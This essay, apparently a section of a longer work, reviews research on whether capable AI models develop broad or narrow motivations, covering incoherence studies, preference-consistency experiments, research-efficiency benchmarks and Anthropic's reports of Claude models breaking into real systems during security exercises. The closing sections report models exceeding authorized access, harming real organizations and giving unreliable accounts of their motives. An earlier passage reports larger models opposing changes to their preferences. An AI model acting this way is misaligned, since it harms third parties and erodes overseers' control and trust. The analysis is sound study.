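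In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that people will probably not create artificial general intelligence (AGI) by an evolution-like search. In the analogy he rejects, an automated search does most of the design work and produces an AI that can think without further help from the search. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write, an animal's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult animal to the trained model. In his comparison, engineers take the place of evolution. They would write the AI's reward function and so determine how many things it is rewarded for.

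Language models fit the analogy with natural selection better than Byrnes expected AGI to. Engineers design the network and the training method, but gradient descent finds the weights, and the finished model can answer hard questions while its weights stay fixed. Patel notes that training also produced the ability to learn from examples within a conversation, which nobody programmed directly. Still, the comparison between innate drives and the reward function is useful, because developers choose what to reward.

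Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects more broadly that evolution's results are no guide to what AI training will produce. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in AI's abilities that leaves safety methods behind.) Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. When an animal dies, all that learning disappears, and only small changes in the population's genes remain. AI developers would never train models so wastefully. Pope overstates the loss, because crows and apes learn from each other, but most of what an animal learns probably does die with it.

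Pope also denies that the human failure to pursue fitness resembles a trained model going wrong in a new setting. People today, he argues, are new learners who grew up in the modern world, not ancient humans who moved into it. This is a fair point about people, but it applies less well to the beetles that try to mate with beer bottles, because their mate preferences are probably mostly inborn.

Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. If we had to ignore any case whose mechanism we understood and didn't expect to recur exactly, we could learn very little from history. This is a good defense of using evolution to suggest what might go wrong. It supports premise 5 less, because under that premise the same cause operates in both evolution and training. Defenders of the premise therefore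 need to name a cause that the two share. Bodily needs and relearning in every generation don't qualify, but limited foresight in varied surroundings might.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding, because developers choose both the surroundings and what to reward. Breeders must wait for useful variations to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so developers may have finer control. If this comparison is right, the breeding experiments may be a better guide to AI than wild crows and apes are. Breeding Tryon's rats for success in a maze seems to have strengthened their desire for food. Training a model for high scores could similarly strengthen whatever inclination earns the scores, without giving the model an interest in anything else.

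## Whether capable AI systems have broad or narrow motivations

Researchers can also look for motivations directly in trained models, instead of inferring them from how training works. This is difficult partly because developers train a chatbot to play a character, usually a friendly assistant that seems interested in whatever the user brings up. Such a model may write that it loves learning even if it has no tendency to seek information. The character is the manner and opinions the model has learned to display, while a motivation affects what the model does, even when nobody has asked about it. The two can overlap, because a model may also act as its character would, but what a model writes about itself is weak evidence of what it would give up to get something.

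### Consistent and erratic errors

A single-goal maximizer with the wrong goal would tend to fail in the same direction every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* tests whether language models fail like this, following up the 2023 survey in which people judged more intelligent AI models to be less coherent. The researchers usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

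error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers are right on average but individually wrong.

Suppose four AI systems each try to keep a room at 20 degrees. Half of each system's attempts end at the first temperature in the table and half at the second.

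| System | Temperatures | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 15, 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| C | 19, 27 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 0.64 |
| D | 19.9, 20.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Systems A, B and C are equally inaccurate, but only A behaves as if it were aiming for a warmer room. The researchers applied the same idea to the probability a model gave each answer on multiple-choice questions, and to which automatic tests the model's code passed on programming tasks.

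### Reasoning length, model size and difficulty

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The clearest result was that errors were more incoherent on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

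This doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic mistakes, since a model that is already confused may take longer to finish. Some evidence supports that explanation. When the researchers set the models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even as a model improves. For example, if system C reduced its bias² from 9 to 1 and its variance from 16 to 8, its error would fall from 25 to 9, but its incoherence would rise from 64% to 89%.

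Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If system C could average four attempts, its variance would fall from 16 to 4 and its incoherence from 64% to 31%. But a model acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

The researchers also trained small networks to copy, step by step, a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

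### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger. For example, in the Gemma 3 models it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The critique also argues that the small networks in the bowl experiment failed because they lacked skill, so their bias does not show whether they had the wrong goal.

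A more basic objection is that a nearly perfect model can score as highly incoherent. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Similarly, System D controls the temperature better than the other three systems, but it gets the highest possible incoherence score because its tiny errors are all scatter. A high score is therefore no reason to think that a model would be bad at pursuing a goal.

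One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that the study had measured only whether a model makes the same errors each time it tries a task. He also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that capable AI won't automatically act as a consistent maximizer, because almost none of the ways a complex system could behave over time amount to maximizing one fixed thing. The critique quotes the AI model Claude Opus 4.5's reply that almost none of those behaviors produce grammatical English either, yet language models write it. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and developers are trying hard to make models that pursue difficult tasks reliably.

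As with animals, a measure of coherence can't show how many terminal motivations a model has. The researchers acknowledge that they need tasks with known right answers, which limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals. Their results still make it less likely that 2025 models' failures on long, hard tasks came mostly from steadily pursuing one wrong goal.

More capable models could still have that problem. Part of a model's bias can come from a difference between what developers reward and what they intend. The researchers worry that if developers rewarded the wrong thing, this part would come to make up most of the model's error, because the other errors would shrink as models improved.

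### Consistent preferences in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked the questions with the options in both orders.

They then looked for a set of values that would explain each model's choices. Their formula gives each outcome *x* an average value μ and a variance σ², and predicts how often the model will prefer *x* to *y*:

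P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average value of 1, a goldfish 0 and a hamster −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the parrot over the goldfish about 84% of the time, and over the hamster about 98% of the time. No set of values could fit circular preferences, such as usually choosing the parrot over the goldfish, the goldfish over the hamster, and the hamster over the parrot.

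The formula fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability, as consistent choice requires.

Some of the preferences seemed to be instrumental. In 20 short scenarios, the models judged two starting situations that had different chances of leading to a good result. Larger models increasingly valued each situation by its likely result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances.

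None of this shows whether the models have one terminal motivation or many. A paperclip maximizer could rank all 500 outcomes with perfect consistency by how many paperclips each would produce. The models' rankings look more varied than that, but the variety may come from human text. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and they suspect this is because their training text overlaps. If so, greater capability may have made the models better at learning what people tend to prefer without giving them any additional motivations.

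### Are these preferences stable, and are they motivations?

Averaging over both orders removes the effect of option order but hides how often it occurs. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between every two outcomes, which is reasonable. But a model that usually preferred the parrot and sometimes picked the first option would get a stable ranking, even though many of its answers depended on the order. The models also could not answer that they had no preference, so some choices may reflect the format.

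*The Hot Mess of AI* gives reason to doubt that such answers are always stable. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. Its responses didn't show a settled preference, though it may still have one.

*Utility Engineering* itself adds another complication. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different amount up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely matched the pattern of impatience that makes pigeons reverse their choices as a reward gets nearer. Among models whose answers were consistent enough to fit, larger ones generally matched this pattern better. Mazeika and colleagues see this as a sign that the models give the future considerable weight, but the same impatience could make a model abandon its earlier plan.

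The answers may also describe a character rather than the model's own motivations, since choosing a parrot in a hypothetical question has no consequences for the model. The researchers partly addressed this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models chose their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time, but these choices were still hypothetical.

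Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the values from activity inside the network, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests the formula isn't just imposing order on random answers. But a model may represent a preference only to predict what people will write, without being motivated by it.

There is also some evidence against taking a model's stated character at face value. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, but according to Mazeika and colleagues, it may deny this when asked outright.

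### How a model can be both consistent and erratic

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. *Utility Engineering* measures what a model usually prefers when it has to answer with one letter, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how a model's mistakes vary on difficult tasks. A model could have consistent preferences and still make inconsistent mistakes, just as a chess player who wants to win every game may blunder in a different way each time.

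Longer tasks also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and can't recover. It will complete a one-step task 99% of the time but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, even if its goal never changes. So larger models could have more stable preferences while their remaining failures on hard tasks stayed erratic.

Neither result supports the idea that capability by itself produces broad motivations. Larger models do seem to resist changes to their preferences more, at least in their answers. When Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. That fits Bostrom's expectation that agents usually have a reason to protect their goals, though the study didn't find that models act to prevent such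 changes.

### Better experimenters

More capable models are much better at exploring when a task requires it. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to solve tasks in environments it has never seen. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the test's levels.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful requests. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding model ran the experiments, to limit how much programming skill affected the comparison. Each attempt could use a powerful chip for up to 40 hours.

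The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

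Efficient experimenting on a set task is no sign of curiosity, because every experiment could help a model get a higher score. A strong liking for novelty would probably make a model less efficient, because the model would use computing time on interesting but useless experiments. In the example with two levers, the agent that calculates would score higher on TasteVal than the one with a novelty bonus.

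The models also did nothing very new. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component that was absent from the published literature. But the experts' submissions didn't either, so this is poor evidence that models are less curious than people. The time limit and the clear score may have encouraged both models and experts to rely on known methods.

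TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth studying. That ability is harder to score because experts disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimated that researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels about 77% of the time. Even a model that did well on such a benchmark might only be good at predicting which problems researchers find interesting.

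### First attempts at real work

Models do less well on tasks without a clear score. The research group Epoch AI tests them on work its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, the leading models scored 65% on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round with six models, none of which met the standard for an Epoch employee. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

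This seems to conflict with TasteVal, where models run one experiment after another. The likely explanation is that TasteVal gives a model a new score after each experiment, which shows whether it is improving. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the importance of this by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, though four tasks are too few for this to be statistically significant. (The experts had still been able to see their scores.)

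An agent that liked investigating things for their own sake might have continued past its first attempt even without a score, so the Epoch results are some evidence against a strong exploratory drive. But the models may have stopped because they overestimated the quality of their work, or because training had taught them to finish promptly.

### Models with time to spare

Zoo orangutans explore more than wild ones partly because they have free time, so it would be useful to know what a capable model does without a task. But a language model produces nothing until someone runs it, and telling it to do whatever it likes is itself an instruction. If it then chose to read about whales, it might be interested in them, or it might be doing what it had learned a curious assistant would do.

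TasteVal provides a little evidence about what models do with spare time, although the models still had a task. While an experiment ran, a model could read and think without using up its computing budget. In one version, Jaffe and Sherburn prevented Opus 5.0 from going idle until it had written a large amount of text or the experiment had finished. Under this rule, it searched the research literature much more widely and often predicted the results of experiments.

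A very curious model might have read that widely without being made to. However, Opus 5.0 may have learned in training to stop once it had a workable plan, which could suppress curiosity much as danger does in wild apes. The extra reading may also have been just a way to get a better score.

A better test would adapt the experiment with thirsty monkeys. Researchers would give a model a limited budget for its task and let it spend some of that budget on information that would not affect the result. To separate the effects of character training from those of capability, they could train one copy of the model as a curious assistant and another as a businesslike one. If only the curious copy spent its budget on the useless information, the behavior would come from its character training and not be a by-product of intelligence. It would still be a real motivation if it persisted across many situations.

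Premise 5 would gain support if more capable models gave up more to get useless information than less capable models with the same character training. Researchers would also have to rule out that developers had rewarded novelty directly.

### Reckless pursuit of an assigned task

The clearest recent case of narrow behavior in a very general system is a set of four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Each attempt lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

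Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task", and that they tended to misread or dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. One model looked for money and online accounts, but only because it needed them for the exercise, as we would expect from instrumental convergence.

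This shows that a model with very broad abilities can behave for many hours as if only one thing mattered. It doesn't show that the model is a single-goal maximizer, because the task came from its instructions, and it would have worked on something else if told to. A paperclip maximizer would want paperclips whatever it was told. The models may instead have a general motivation to complete whatever task they have. Training that rewards success could have strengthened this motivation, as the comparison with Tryon's rats suggests.

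Other considerations had some influence. One model stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real, and another attacked less often when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clues that it lacked permission. This behavior could reflect a second motivation, such as avoiding harm, or learned rules about when to stop. Either would be weak, since the model that had stopped continued the attack in most reruns.

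The same model can also behave differently from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond what the testers had allowed, affecting real people and organizations.

The incidents also show that a model's account of its motives is unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for its behavior. But when the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote.

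Capability does not seem to lead inevitably to recklessness. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training made the newer models less prone to biased reasoning. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real incident.
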